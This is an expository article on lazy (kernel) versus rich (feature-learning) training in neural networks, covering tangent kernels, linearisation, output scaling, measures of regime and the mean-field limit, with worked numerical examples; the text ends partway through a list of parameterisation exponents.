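# Lazy and Rich Training in Deep Neural Networks: What Separates Them and Why the Kernel Picture Fails for Practical Networks

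## Linearised networks, tangent kernels and how the two regimes are told apart

Lazy training and rich training are two ways a neural network can fit its data. A neural network is a function with many adjustable weights, and training changes them gradually until the outputs match the training examples. In the lazy regime (or kernel regime), the weights stay close to their random starting values, and the network behaves like a linear model, a weighted sum of features that existed before training. In the rich regime (or feature-learning regime), training changes the features too, so the hidden layers represent the inputs in a way that depends on the task. Both regimes can bring the training error to zero, but they generally produce different functions, which can differ a lot on new inputs.

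The mathematics of the lazy regime dates from June 2018, when Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler proved in *Neural Tangent Kernel* that an infinitely wide network, suitably scaled, trains exactly like a kernel method, an older and much better understood model. Chizat and Bach introduced the word "lazy" that December in a note that they expanded with Oyallon into *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018). The three traced the effect to the scale of the model rather than to its width as such, and doubted that it explains the success of practical networks. In *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, Woodworth, Golan and colleagues (2019) contrasted "kernel" with "rich", and mentioned "active" and "adaptive" as other names for the rich regime. By 2026 the lazy regime had become standard theory with well-known limits. In the survey *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep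 Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), including Jacot, count it among the field's solvable models but call it unrealistic because it leaves out feature learning and often overstates how much data a network needs.

### The linearised model

Write f(x; w) for the output of a network with weights w on an input x, and take that output to be a single number. The training set has P examples, each an input xᵢ with a target yᵢ. The squared loss adds up the errors:

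L(w) = ½ Σᵢ (f(xᵢ; w) − yᵢ)²

Gradient descent starts from random weights w₀ and repeatedly steps in the direction that lowers L fastest. If the steps are very small, the weights trace a smooth path in time t, with dw/dt = −∇L(w). Theorists mostly study this idealised path because they can analyse it with calculus.

Now suppose the weights never get far from w₀. Then a first-order Taylor expansion, which replaces a curve by its tangent line, should describe the network well:

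f_lin(x; w) = f(x; w₀) + ∇f(x; w₀) · (w − w₀)

The gradient ∇f(x; w₀) has one entry per weight, and each entry is the rate at which the output at x changes as that weight changes. The linearised model uses these entries as features and is linear in the weights, like ordinary regression. It is usually not linear in the input, because the gradient depends on x through the network's nonlinear layers, so a linearised image classifier can still have very curved boundaries between its classes.

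A single neuron, f(x; w) = tanh(wx) with x = 1 and w₀ = 1, shows how the linear approximation gets worse as the weight moves away from its initial value. At w₀, the output is 0.762 and its slope in w is 0.420. At w = 1.1, the linearised output is 0.804, close to the true output of 0.800. At w = 2, the linearised output is 1.182, which is outside the range of tanh, while the true output is 0.964 and the slope has dropped to 0.071. In real networks with millions of weights, the approximation likewise depends on whether the gradients at the end of training still resemble those at the start.

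If training changes only the last layer's weights, the network is linear in the trained parameters, so its linearisation is exact, as Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) point out in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*.

### The tangent kernel and the order of learning

The tangent kernel, or NTK for "neural tangent kernel", compares two inputs by comparing their gradients:

K(x, x') = ∇f(x; w) · ∇f(x'; w)

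If K(x, x') is large, a weight change that raises the output at x' also raises it at x. (Computed from an actual finite network, this is the *empirical* kernel; its limit as the layers widen without bound is the *infinite* one.)

The kernel appears as soon as one asks how the outputs move during training. Call the error on example i its residual, rᵢ = f(xᵢ; w) − yᵢ. The gradient of the loss is Σᵢ rᵢ ∇f(xᵢ; w), so the weights move at the rate −Σᵢ rᵢ ∇f(xᵢ; w). By the chain rule, the output at any input x moves at the rate ∇f(x; w) · dw/dt. Putting these together:

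df(x; w)/dt = −Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ) rᵢ

On the training inputs themselves, with the P residuals stacked into a vector r and the kernel values K(xᵢ, xⱼ) into a P × P matrix K, this becomes

dr/dt = −K r

The equation holds exactly for every network under gradient flow, lazy or rich. It is difficult to analyse because K depends on the weights, which change during training.

If K stays fixed, the equation has the solution r(t) = exp(−Kt) r(0). Each eigenvector of K is a pattern of errors across the training set that K only rescales, by its eigenvalue λ. The component of the residuals along that eigenvector shrinks as exp(−λt), independently of the other components, so gradient descent learns the patterns with large eigenvalues first.

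The differences in speed can be large. Jacot and colleagues computed the kernel's three largest eigenvalues for 512 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, using a network of width 10,000, and got 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. At those rates, the error halves in about 15 units of training time along the top pattern, which is nearly constant across the digits, and in about 640 and 890 units along the next two. To test the formula, they gave networks of widths 100, 1,000 and 10,000 an initial error that lay entirely along the pattern with eigenvalue 0.00108. The wider the network, the more closely its error followed the predicted exponential. Narrow networks converged faster than predicted, possibly because their kernels grew during training.

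After a long time, provided that all the eigenvalues are positive, every residual is zero. Adding up the changes at a new input x over the whole of training gives the end point:

f(x) = f₀(x) + k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ (y − f₀)

where k(x) lists the kernel values between x and the training inputs, f₀(x) is the network's output at x before training, and f₀ without an argument lists those outputs on the training set. If the initial output is zero, this is exactly kernel regression. The prediction is a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples, with the weights that reproduce the training targets. The layers of the network matter only through K. Stopping early leaves the small-eigenvalue patterns mostly unlearned, and Jacot and colleagues suggest that this can help, since those patterns are typically the noisier ones.

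### Which solution gradient descent reaches

A network with far more weights than training examples can usually fit its data in infinitely many ways, all with the same loss. The training procedure's tendency to reach one of these solutions rather than another is called its implicit bias, and for a linear model we can derive it by hand.

Take the predictor β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ and a single training example, x = (1, 2) with target 2. Fitting it means solving one equation in two unknowns:

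β₁ + 2β₂ = 2

The solutions form a line in the plane that passes through (2, 0) and (0, 1). The gradient of the loss is always the residual times (1, 2), so gradient descent can only move β along the direction (1, 2), which is perpendicular to the line of solutions. Starting from (0, 0), it therefore stops at (0.4, 0.8), the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm (the square root of the sum of squares). The solution with the smallest sum of absolute values is instead (0, 1), which diagonal linear networks can reach in the rich regime.

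The same argument holds with more examples. Each step is a linear combination of the training inputs, and the set of solutions is perpendicular to all of them, so gradient descent ends at the solution nearest its starting point.

For a linearised network, the features are the gradients at w₀, so training finds the smallest change in the weights that fits the data. Which function this produces depends on the features. Suppose the predictor above has weights u₁ and u₂, with β₁ = 2u₁ and β₂ = u₂. It can express the same functions as before, but its kernel is now 4x₁x₁' + x₂x₂' rather than x₁x₁' + x₂x₂'. The equation becomes 2u₁ + 2u₂ = 2, whose smallest solution is u = (0.5, 0.5), which gives β = (1, 0.5). This predictor fits the same data perfectly but differs from the earlier one, because a given change in β₁ now requires only half as large a change in its weight.

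The kernel norm of a function is the length of the shortest weight displacement that produces it. Apart from the initial output, lazy training reaches the function with the smallest kernel norm among those that fit the data. Changing the training outputs by an amount c along a pattern with eigenvalue λ requires a squared norm of c²/λ, so the patterns that gradient descent learns quickly also need little weight movement. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) illustrates this with ordinary curve fitting. In the standard Legendre family, high-degree polynomials are smaller in mean square and so need larger coefficients. Gradient descent from zero therefore fits as much of the data as it can with low degrees and uses high degrees sparingly to fit what is left, such as noise.

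The network's initial output also affects its predictions after training. If the two-weight example (in its original form) starts at (1, 0) instead of (0, 0), gradient descent stops at (1.2, 0.4), which is the old answer (0.4, 0.8) plus a leftover of (0.8, −0.4). The leftover contributes 0.8 − 0.8 = 0 on the training example, so training never removes it, but it affects predictions elsewhere. In a randomly initialised network, the leftover is random too and adds noise to test predictions. Researchers often remove it, either by subtracting f(x; w₀) from the output throughout or by building the network from two identical halves whose outputs start with opposite signs and cancel.

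### Measuring the regime

Training is lazy when the tangent kernel stays as it was at initialisation, and rich when the data change it substantially. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) applies this distinction strictly, placing a network in the linear regime only if the kernel's rate of change is exactly zero and in the feature-learning regime otherwise. By that standard, almost every network counts as rich. A continuous scale is more useful for networks of finite width. *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes* (Karkada, 2024) describes a single richness setting that moves a finite network's behaviour smoothly from lazy to rich.

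Researchers commonly use five measurements to place a network on that scale. In the table, the subscript 0 means before training and t means after some training. ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries, and a ReLU is a neuron that outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise.

| Measurement | How to compute it | Value in perfectly lazy training |
|---|---|---|
| Relative change of the kernel | ‖K_t − K₀‖ / ‖K₀‖ | 0 |
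| Distance moved by the weights | ‖w_t − w₀‖ / ‖w₀‖ | close to 0 |
| Stability of the on/off pattern | share of ReLU neurons that are on for the same inputs as before training | close to 100% |
| Alignment of kernel and labels | similarity between K_t and the matrix yyᵀ, from 0 to 1 | same as before training |
| Agreement with the linearised model | gap between the test outputs of f and f_lin after training each from w₀ | 0 |

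The change of the kernel follows the definition most closely, but there is more than one way to count it. If K simply doubles, the relative change is 1, a large number, even though the eigenvectors are the same and training has only sped up. Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, used a distance that ignores overall size:

1 − Tr(K_t K₀ᵀ) / (‖K_t‖ ‖K₀‖)

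This distance stays at zero when the kernel only grows in scale. Dividing the distance between the kernels at two nearby moments by the time between them gives a kernel velocity, which shows when in training the kernel changes.

Relying on the kernel alone has two problems. The first is that the full tangent kernel is often infeasible to compute, as Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) found even for moderately sized vision models in *Decoupling Dynamical Richness from Representation Learning*. They used the activations of the last hidden layer instead. The more serious problem is that a kernel can change for reasons unrelated to learning. They trained a network on MNIST with a negligible learning rate and strong weight decay, a penalty that shrinks all weights towards zero. After 200 epochs (passes through the data), its test accuracy was 10.0%, which is chance level. Yet the similarity between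 its last-layer kernel and the initial one had fallen from 1.0 to 0.20, which on its own would strongly suggest rich training.

Distance in weight space takes the least computation to measure and is probably the easiest measure to misread. Lazy training works because tiny changes to very many weights can add up to a large change in the output. So a small distance is consistent with lazy training, but no universal threshold marks where rich training begins. Lee and colleagues trained ReLU networks with three hidden layers on 128 MNIST images and found that, as the width n grew, the relative movement of the first and last layers shrank like 1/√n, and that of the layers between them like 1/n. Comparing weight distances across networks of different widths therefore takes some care.

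Chizat and colleagues measured how much of the neurons' on/off pattern stayed the same during training, and treated values near 100% as a strong sign that the network had effectively become linear in its weights. They did so because a ReLU network's gradients jump whenever a neuron switches on or off for some input. But a stable pattern is not enough by itself. A network of purely linear layers has no neurons that switch on or off, yet its kernel can still change a great deal, because each layer's gradient depends on the weights of the other layers.

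Alignment with the labels indicates whether the kernel has changed in a useful direction. With labels of +1 and −1, the matrix yyᵀ has the entry +1 for two examples of the same class and −1 for two of different classes, so a kernel that resembles it treats members of a class as similar. The *rise* in alignment during training is what helps identify the regime, since a fixed kernel may suit the task from the start. Even the rise is an imprecise measure. In *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, Chou, Le and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer networks to classify clouds of points and controlled the degree of richness with a scale factor. Alignment distinguished the settings less well than their own measure, which is based on how easily a linear readout can separate the classes in the hidden layer. When they instead varied the quality of the starting features, the alignment between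 hidden activations and labels ranked the settings in the wrong order.

The remaining test, and the most direct, compares the network with a separately trained linearised model. Chizat and colleagues define lazy training this way. The network and its linearisation always follow similar paths early on, and training is lazy if the paths are still close when it stops. For classifiers, the two models can be compared using a distance that Fort and colleagues applied to pairs of networks. It is the number of test examples on which the two models predict different labels, divided by the number expected if they made independent errors at the same rates. With ten classes and 10% error each, independent models would disagree on about 19% of examples. A distance of 0 means identical predictions, and 1 means that the models disagree as often as independent ones would. The test requires a second training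 run, on a model that needs the gradients of the whole original network.

### What counts as feature learning

Researchers use "feature learning" as a synonym for the rich regime but have not agreed on a definition. Simon and colleagues call its definition "much debated" and list a formal definition of learned features among the field's open problems. By their account, researchers agree at least that feature learning requires the network's hidden activations on a given input to change from their values at initialisation.

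This minimum connects directly to the tangent kernel. If the last layer computes a weighted sum of hidden activations h(x), the gradient with respect to its weights is h(x), so these weights contribute the term h(x) · h(x') to the kernel. That term changes when the activations change by more than a rotation.

Some definitions of feature learning are stricter. *The Geometry of Statistical Feature Learning in Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* (2026) requires that the feature space change during training and come to align with the target. A method that starts with excellent features and keeps them therefore does not count as feature learning.

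Usage differs most on whether the new features must also be *better*. Nam and colleagues separate a dynamical sense of the term, in which features change in ways no linear model allows, from a representational one, in which they become more useful for the task. To illustrate the difference, they trained a four-layer network on MNIST digits, with the correct label written into the first ten pixels of every training image and random labels in those pixels of the test images. Full training was rich in the dynamical sense, but the resulting network relied on the label pixels and did badly on the test. Training only the last layer, which is lazy by construction, produced a network that relied on the whole image and generalised better.

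## Multiplying the output: how any model can be made lazy

Chizat and colleagues attributed lazy training to the scale of a model's output rather than to its number of parameters. If a smooth model's output is zero at the start of training, multiplying that output by a large enough constant α makes training lazy, even if the model has only one weight. The number of parameters had seemed responsible because the first proofs that gradient descent can bring a network's training error to zero were about networks with enormous numbers of neurons, whose weights barely moved. The normalisation used in those proofs also implicitly fixed the output scale.

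A large multiplier α makes a model lazy because the weights need to change only slightly to fit the training data. To raise the final output from 0 to 1 with α = 100, the model's output before multiplication has to change by only 0.01, and the weights move so little that the model's gradients stay nearly the same.

### Comparing the fall in loss with the change in gradients

Let h(w) be the list of the model's outputs on the P training inputs and y* the list of targets, so that the squared loss is L(w) = ½‖h(w) − y*‖². Let Dh be the matrix of first derivatives, with one row of gradients per example, and D²h the array of second derivatives. The norms ‖Dh‖ and ‖D²h‖ are the most that a unit step in the weights can change the outputs and the gradients, respectively.

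Now take one small gradient step, w₁ = w₀ − η∇L(w₀). The loss falls by about η‖∇L(w₀)‖², so

relative fall in loss ≈ η ‖∇L(w₀)‖² / L(w₀)

The weights move a distance η‖∇L(w₀)‖, which bounds how much the gradients can change:

relative change in Dh ≤ η ‖∇L(w₀)‖ ‖D²h(w₀)‖ / ‖Dh(w₀)‖

Training is lazy if the loss falls a long way before the gradients have changed much. So divide the change in Dh by the fall in loss, which cancels the step size η. For the squared loss, the size of ∇L is roughly ‖Dh‖ · ‖h − y*‖, and substituting this gives half of the quantity

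κ = ‖h(w₀) − y*‖ · ‖D²h(w₀)‖ / ‖Dh(w₀)‖²

Chizat and colleagues drop the factor of one half and expect lazy training when κ is far below 1. A large initial error raises κ because the weights must move further to correct it. Strong curvature also raises κ, while large gradients lower it.

If we replace h by αh, both kinds of derivative grow by a factor of α, but the first derivative enters squared:

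κ = (1/α) · ‖αh(w₀) − y*‖ · ‖D²h(w₀)‖ / ‖Dh(w₀)‖²

When h(w₀) = 0, the error is ‖y*‖ for every α, so κ is proportional to 1/α. The number of weights does not appear in the formula.

### A model with one weight

The model f(w) = α(w² − 1) starts at w = 1 with a target of 1. Its initial output is 0, so the error is 1. Its slope and second derivative at w = 1 are both 2α, so κ = 2α / (2α)² = 1/(2α).

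Training stops when α(w² − 1) = 1, at w = √(1 + 1/α). The slope is 2αw, so it grows by the same factor as the weight. The linearised model, 2α(w − 1), reaches the target at w = 1 + 1/(2α).

| α | κ | Final weight | Final weight, linearised model | Growth of the slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.005 | 1.005 | 1.005 | 0.5% |
| 10 | 0.05 | 1.049 | 1.050 | 4.9% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.414 | 1.500 | 41% |
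| 0.1 | 5 | 3.317 | 6.000 | 232% |

At α = 100, the two final weights differ by about 0.00001. At α = 0.1, the linearised model ends up far from the true one, and the tangent kernel, which here is the squared slope, becomes 11 times as large. When α is large, the total growth of the slope is almost exactly κ.

### From one step to the whole of training

One gradient step near the start says little about where training ends, so Chizat and colleagues proved a theorem about the whole path. Suppose that the initial output is zero, that the model's gradients vary without jumps, and that gradient flow runs for a fixed time. Then, as α grows:

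- the weights move by O(1/α), meaning at most a constant times 1/α;
- they stay within O(1/α²) of the weights of the linearised model;
- the outputs stay within O(1/α) of the linearised model's outputs.

The loss does not have to be convex. *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks* (Geiger, Spigler and colleagues, 2020) gives a short argument for the first of these rates. Fitting the data requires the multiplied output to change by order 1. The gradient of the unmultiplied model does not depend on α, so the weights have to move by about 1/α. The error of a linear approximation grows with the square of this distance, so it is about 1/α² for the unmultiplied model and about 1/α after multiplying by α.

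The constants in the theorem can grow exponentially with training time, but for the squared loss, Chizat and colleagues found that the gap between the outputs grows at most like K²/α, where K is roughly the number of gradient steps. Training ten times as long may therefore need an α a hundred times larger for the same guarantee.

To remove the time limit, they assumed a strongly convex loss (one that curves upwards at least as steeply as some parabola, as the squared loss does) and a tangent kernel whose eigenvalues on the training set are all positive at the start. As long as the weights stay inside a certain ball around w₀, the smallest eigenvalue stays above a fixed positive number, so the loss falls exponentially. The weights can therefore move only a finite total distance, proportional to 1/α. If α is large enough, they never reach the edge of the ball, and the model converges to a perfect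 fit. A similar bound holds on new inputs, so the lazy model also generalises like its linearisation.

Real training computes each step from a random batch of examples, and the resulting noise could push the weights out of the ball. Oberweis and Cayci (2025), in *Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics in the Lazy Training Regime*, modelled training as a continuous path with random noise that dies away at a minimum. They proved that for large enough α, the weights stay in the ball forever with high probability, and the expected loss falls exponentially while they do. The proof also needs a limit on the curvature of the loss, and they showed that smooth networks with enough parameters satisfy it.

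### Controlling the training speed and the initial output

Multiplying the output by α multiplies the tangent kernel by α², and the kernel sets how fast the errors shrink. In the one-weight model, the kernel starts at 4α², which is 40,000 for α = 100 and 0.04 for α = 0.1. Gradient descent on a squared loss becomes unstable once the learning rate times the kernel exceeds 2, so at α = 100 the learning rate would have to stay below 0.00005. Chizat and colleagues therefore divide the loss by α², which does not move its minima and makes every model start learning at the same speed. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023) divides the learning rate by α² instead, which has the same effect.

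The 1/α² rule for the learning rate holds only for lazy networks. *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength* (Atanasov, Meterez and colleagues, 2024) divided the outputs of several kinds of network by a constant γ, which plays the role of 1/α, and varied it from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁵. The best learning rate was proportional to γ² (equivalent to 1/α²) for lazy networks, but to γ^(2/L) for very rich networks with L layers of weights.

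The one-weight model shows where the second exponent comes from. Gradient descent must also remain stable at the end of training, where the kernel is 4α²w² = 4α² + 4α. When α is large, the first term dominates and the largest stable learning rate is proportional to 1/α². When α is small, the second term dominates and the rate is proportional to 1/α, or γ. This matches γ^(2/L), with L = 2 because the model squares its weight. Atanasov and colleagues also drove vision transformers to the lazy limit on a large dataset, and believe they were the first to do so with this type of network.

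The zero initial output matters. Without the −1, the one-weight model becomes f(w) = αw², and its output starts at α. With α = 100 and a target of 1, the weight has to fall from 1 to 0.1, which shrinks the slope by 90%. κ is 0.495, and raising α further only brings it closer to ½. Geiger and colleagues encountered this problem in practice when they multiplied the output by a large α without first subtracting its initial value, and training did not converge. For α around 1 or much smaller, subtracting it made no difference.

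Subtracting the initial output avoids the problem without changing the gradients. Chou and colleagues did this when they varied the richness of deep networks. The alternative is symmetrised initialisation, which pairs every hidden neuron with another that has the same incoming weights and the opposite outgoing weight. Each pair's contributions to the output cancel at first, but they stop cancelling because training moves the two neurons' incoming weights in opposite directions.

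Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *A type of generalization error induced by initialization in deep neural networks*, pair whole networks instead and multiply the difference between the two copies by √2/2. Each copy contributes half of the original tangent kernel, so the kernel is unchanged while the initial output is zero. They also showed that a random initial output increases a lazy network's squared test error, on average, by the error the network would make in reconstructing its own initial function from that function's values at the training inputs.

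### Larger initial weights act like a larger multiplier

Everyone who trains a network has to choose the size of its initial weights, and in many networks this choice has the same effect as multiplying the output by a constant, which few people do explicitly. A model is q-homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by a positive number s multiplies its output by s^q. A ReLU network with q layers and no bias terms is q-homogeneous because each layer contributes one factor of s. Doubling the initial weights of such a network with three layers therefore has the same effect as setting α = 8. Bias terms generally break the equivalence because they pass through fewer layers than the input does.

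The equivalence holds throughout training. Let w = s·v. Then f(x; w) = s^q f(x; v), so v is the weight vector of a network with unscaled initial weights and an output multiplier of s^q. Under gradient flow on w, v follows the same path as it would in that network, but s² times more slowly. First derivatives scale as s^(q−1) and second derivatives as s^(q−2), so the ratio ‖D²h‖ / ‖Dh‖² in κ scales as s^(−q).

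Large initial weights make training lazy, as long as the initial output doesn't grow with them. Woodworth and colleagues rely on this when they vary the initialisation scale instead of multiplying the output. Karkada extends the idea to networks in which each layer has its own multiplier and initial scale. Multiplying only the final output of such a network, with a matching learning rate, reproduces the same training at any richness.

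### What κ leaves open

A small κ is sufficient for lazy training but not necessary. κ depends on the curvature in the most curved direction in weight space, but training may never move in that direction. For example, the model f(w₁, w₂) = w₁ + 50w₂², started at (0, 0) with target 1, has an error of 1, a gradient of (1, 0) and a largest second derivative of 100, so κ = 100. The slope in w₂ is 100w₂, which is zero at the start, so training changes only w₁ and the model follows its linearisation exactly.

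A more serious dispute is whether rescaling explains why very wide networks are lazy. Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020) argue in *On the linearity of large non-linear models* that it does not. They split κ into the initial error ‖h(w₀) − y*‖ and the curvature factor ‖D²h(w₀)‖ / ‖Dh(w₀)‖². Multiplying the output by α is equivalent to dividing the targets by α instead, which shrinks the error and leaves the curvature factor unchanged. A standard wide network is trained on unscaled targets, so its initial error is of order 1, and κ is small because the curvature factor falls as the width grows.

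Liu and colleagues are right that multiplying the output and widening the network are different mechanisms. Chizat and colleagues' own calculation for wide two-layer networks does not depend on adding a multiplier by hand. This limits what the multiplier can explain about infinite width, but a model still needs neither great width nor many weights to train lazily.

### A student network learns from a three-neuron teacher

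Chizat and colleagues first tested how well lazy training performs on a task where they knew the right features. The teacher was a two-layer ReLU network with three hidden neurons and random weights. The student had the same architecture but more neurons, and its initial weights were random with standard deviation τ. It learned to reproduce the teacher's outputs on random inputs from the unit sphere. The student is 2-homogeneous, so the variance τ² acts like α.

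With two-dimensional inputs, each neuron can be plotted as a point in the plane, in the direction of its incoming weights and further out if its outgoing weight is larger. In a student with 20 neurons and 15 training examples, neurons with small initial weights moved far and settled along the teacher's three directions. When the initial weights were large, every neuron moved only slightly and the points stayed scattered. The training loss was close to zero in both cases. The pattern was the same with 200 neurons and 200 examples, at τ = 0.1 and τ = 2. When the lazy student started without twinned neurons, its neurons moved a little further because training also had to cancel the initial output.

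Simon and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 with 200 neurons, changing the multiplier α itself. The student's weights grew and gathered around the teacher's directions at α = 0.1, but hardly moved at α = 30 while the loss fell.

To measure the effect on new inputs, Chizat and colleagues moved to 100 dimensions, with 50 neurons, 1,000 training examples and ten runs per setting. The test loss rose with τ and then levelled off at exactly that of the linearised model. They also recorded the lowest test loss during training, to check that the lazy students were not doing badly just because they had trained for too long.

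This task suits rich training unusually well because the target depends on only three directions out of 100 and is itself a small network of the same kind as the student. Results on images are mixed. Chizat and colleagues' convolutional networks lost much of their accuracy when made lazy, while Geiger and colleagues' fully connected networks generally did better when lazy.

### When the lazy model has too few parameters

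So far, the lazy model has had enough parameters to fit every training example. Chizat and colleagues also studied the under-parameterised case, where it does not. They proved that for large α, gradient flow still converges exponentially fast, but in general only to a local minimum. Near w₀, the functions the model can produce are approximately weighted sums of its initial gradients. If no such sum matches the target, training stops close to the sum that fits best, even if weights further away would fit much better.

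They tested this with a 50-neuron student in 100 dimensions, which has 5,050 weights. It received 200 fresh examples at every step, so it had to match the teacher on all possible inputs, not just on a fixed training set. A perfect solution existed because 50 neurons can copy the teacher's three. Students with small initial weights reached a low loss, while those with large initial weights stopped at a much higher one. For intermediate initial weights, the loss was still falling slowly when the runs ended. A model can train lazily without many parameters, but the guarantee that lazy training reaches a perfect fit requires many.

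## Infinitely wide networks: one scaling freezes the features, another does not

A wide network adds up the contributions of many neurons, so the sum has to be scaled down to keep it from growing with the width. Dividing it by the square root of the number of neurons makes the network lazy as the width goes to infinity. Dividing by the number of neurons instead, with a matching learning rate, keeps the network rich at any width, so infinite width alone does not determine the regime.

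### How far each neuron has to move

Take a two-layer network with n hidden neurons:

f(x) = n^(−a) Σᵢ vᵢ φ(uᵢ · x)

Here φ is the nonlinearity, and every weight starts at a random value with mean zero and a size that does not depend on n. The exponent a sets the normalisation.

Before training, the n terms have random signs and mostly cancel, so their sum is typically about √n. The initial output is therefore about n^(½−a).

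Training moves all the neurons in directions that reduce the same errors, so their contributions no longer cancel. If each neuron's weights change by a small amount δ, each term changes by about δ and the sum by about nδ. After normalisation, the output changes by n^(1−a) δ. Fitting the data requires a change of order one, so

δ ≈ n^(a−1)

| a | Initial output at n = 10,000 | Movement of each neuron at n = 10,000 | As n grows |
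|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | about 1 | about 1% | neurons stop moving |
| ¾ | about 0.1 | about 10% | neurons stop moving, more slowly |
| 1 | about 0.01 | of order 100% | movement stays the same |

Below a = ½ the initial output grows without limit, and above a = 1 the neurons have to move ever further.

The learning rate also has to change with a. The tangent kernel is a sum of n products of gradients, each product of order n^(−2a), so its size is about n^(1−2a). This is constant for a = ½ but 1/n for a = 1, so a network with a = 1 needs a learning rate n times as large to train at the same speed.

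An a = ½ network is the same as an a = 1 network with an output multiplier α = √n. At n = 10,000, α is 100, so the weights move by about 1/α, which is again 1%.

### A wide network solved by hand

A linear example makes the estimate exact. Let φ(z) = z, with one training input x = 1 and target 1. Start every weight at +1 or −1, with uᵢ = vᵢ in half of the neurons and uᵢ = −vᵢ in the other half, so that the initial output is zero. Under gradient flow, each uᵢ changes in proportion to vᵢ and each vᵢ in proportion to uᵢ. The weights in the first half all grow by a common factor g, while those in the second half shrink by the same factor. The output is then

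f = n^(1−a) (g² − g^(−2)) / 2

and the tangent kernel has grown by the factor (g² + g^(−2)) / 2. Setting f = 1 gives the end of training.

| Width n | Growth of weights, a = ½ | Growth of kernel, a = ½ | Growth of weights, a = 1 | Growth of kernel, a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.1% | 0.50% | 55% | 41% |
| 10,000 | 0.50% | 0.005% | 55% | 41% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05% | 0.00005% | 55% | 41% |

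With a = ½, the kernel changes even less than the weights because the growth in one half of the neurons almost cancels the shrinkage in the other half.

With a = ½, a very wide network can learn even though its features barely change. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, explain this by splitting the change in the output into three parts. The first comes from the change in the last-layer weights acting on the old features, the second from the old last-layer weights acting on the change in the features, and the third from the product of the two changes. At this scaling, the first two are of order one because n tiny changes add up, while the third vanishes as the width grows, leaving the output linear in the weight changes. In the linear example at n = 10,000, the third part supplies about 0.001% of the final output with a = ½ and 9% with a = 1.

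### What Jacot and colleagues proved for deep networks

Jacot and colleagues extended the a = ½ scaling to fully connected networks of any depth. They drew every weight from a standard normal distribution and divided the sum entering each neuron by the square root of its number of terms. This rule is now called the NTK parameterisation.

As the hidden layers widen, the output before training becomes a Gaussian process, a random function whose values at any set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution. The tangent kernel, which varies between random initialisations in a finite network, converges to a fixed function that depends only on the depth, the nonlinearity and the variance of the initial weights. It stays fixed during training, so K is constant in dr/dt = −Kr. *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (2023) reaches the same conclusion for one hidden layer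 by roughly estimating that, at initialisation, the kernel is of order one and its rate of change goes to zero as the width grows.

The limiting kernel can be built up one layer at a time. If K_ℓ is the kernel of the first ℓ layers, then

K_(ℓ+1)(x, x') = K_ℓ(x, x') · Σ'_(ℓ+1)(x, x') + Σ_(ℓ+1)(x, x')

Σ_(ℓ+1) is the average product of a neuron's activations on the two inputs (plus a constant if there are biases), and Σ'_(ℓ+1) is the average product of the nonlinearity's slopes. The Σ_(ℓ+1) term comes from training the newest layer, and the term containing Σ'_(ℓ+1) comes from training all the layers below it. In a linear network without biases, the slopes are 1 and Σ is the same at every layer, so the kernel of an L-layer network is L times Σ and every layer contributes equally. The lower layers of an infinitely wide lazy network therefore learn in the sense that training them changes the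 output.

The theorem covers only a fixed stretch of training time, and in the proof the widths go to infinity one layer after another. It also requires a smooth nonlinearity, which excludes the ReLU, although Jacot and colleagues doubted that this was necessary and used ReLUs in their experiments. According to *The asymptotic spectrum of the Hessian of DNN throughout training* (2019), Arora and colleagues removed the time limit for the squared loss in 2019.

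Jacot and colleagues tested how the kernel behaves at finite width by training four-layer ReLU networks to compute the product of two inputs, using ten random initialisations at each of two widths, 500 and 10,000. At width 500, the kernel differed noticeably between initialisations and grew over 200 training steps. At width 10,000, it was smoother and stayed almost fixed. The average over initialisations was nearly the same at both widths. In another test, with only four training points on a circle, networks of width 50 already produced a spread of final functions close to the one predicted for infinite width. Fitting four points is very easy, however, so this test gives little evidence about how wide a network must be to stay lazy on real data.

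### The mean-field limit: training as a moving distribution

With a = 1, the output is an average over neurons. As n grows, the average depends less and less on which weights the neurons happened to draw and more on the distribution they came from. In the limit,

f(x) = E[v φ(u · x)]

where the expectation runs over the current distribution of the pair (u, v). Training moves the neurons and so reshapes the distribution. With the learning rate scaled up by n, each neuron follows

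dv/dt = −Σⱼ rⱼ φ(u · xⱼ)

du/dt = −Σⱼ rⱼ v φ'(u · xⱼ) xⱼ

where rⱼ is the residual on training example j. A neuron's path depends on its own weights and on the residuals, and the residuals depend on the other neurons only through their average. Physicists call such a description a mean-field theory. Several groups published versions of it for two-layer networks in 2018, among them Mei, Montanari and Nguyen, and Chizat and Bach.

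The incoming weights u move by an order-one amount, so the features φ(u · x) do too. In the limit, the initial output is exactly zero and every random initialisation leads to the same trained function. Microsoft Research's *On infinitely wide neural networks that exhibit feature learning* quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as saying that the variation between initialisations can therefore no longer be used to measure the model's uncertainty.

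The moving distribution is hard to compute for general nonlinearities, but the linear case is simpler. Yang and Hu showed that an infinitely wide two-layer linear network with d inputs and d' outputs trains exactly like a finite one with d + d' neurons and a particular non-random start. For the one-input example above, two neurons are enough, one starting at (u, v) = (1, 0) and the other at (0, 1).

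### Yang and Hu's classification

A deep network offers many more choices than a single exponent a. Yang and Hu described them with three kinds of exponent:

- **a**, one per layer: the network uses the weight matrix W = n^(−a) w, where w holds the numbers that training adjusts;
- **b**, one per layer: the entries of w start with standard deviation n^(−b);
- **c**, one for the whole network: the learning rate is a constant times n^(−c).

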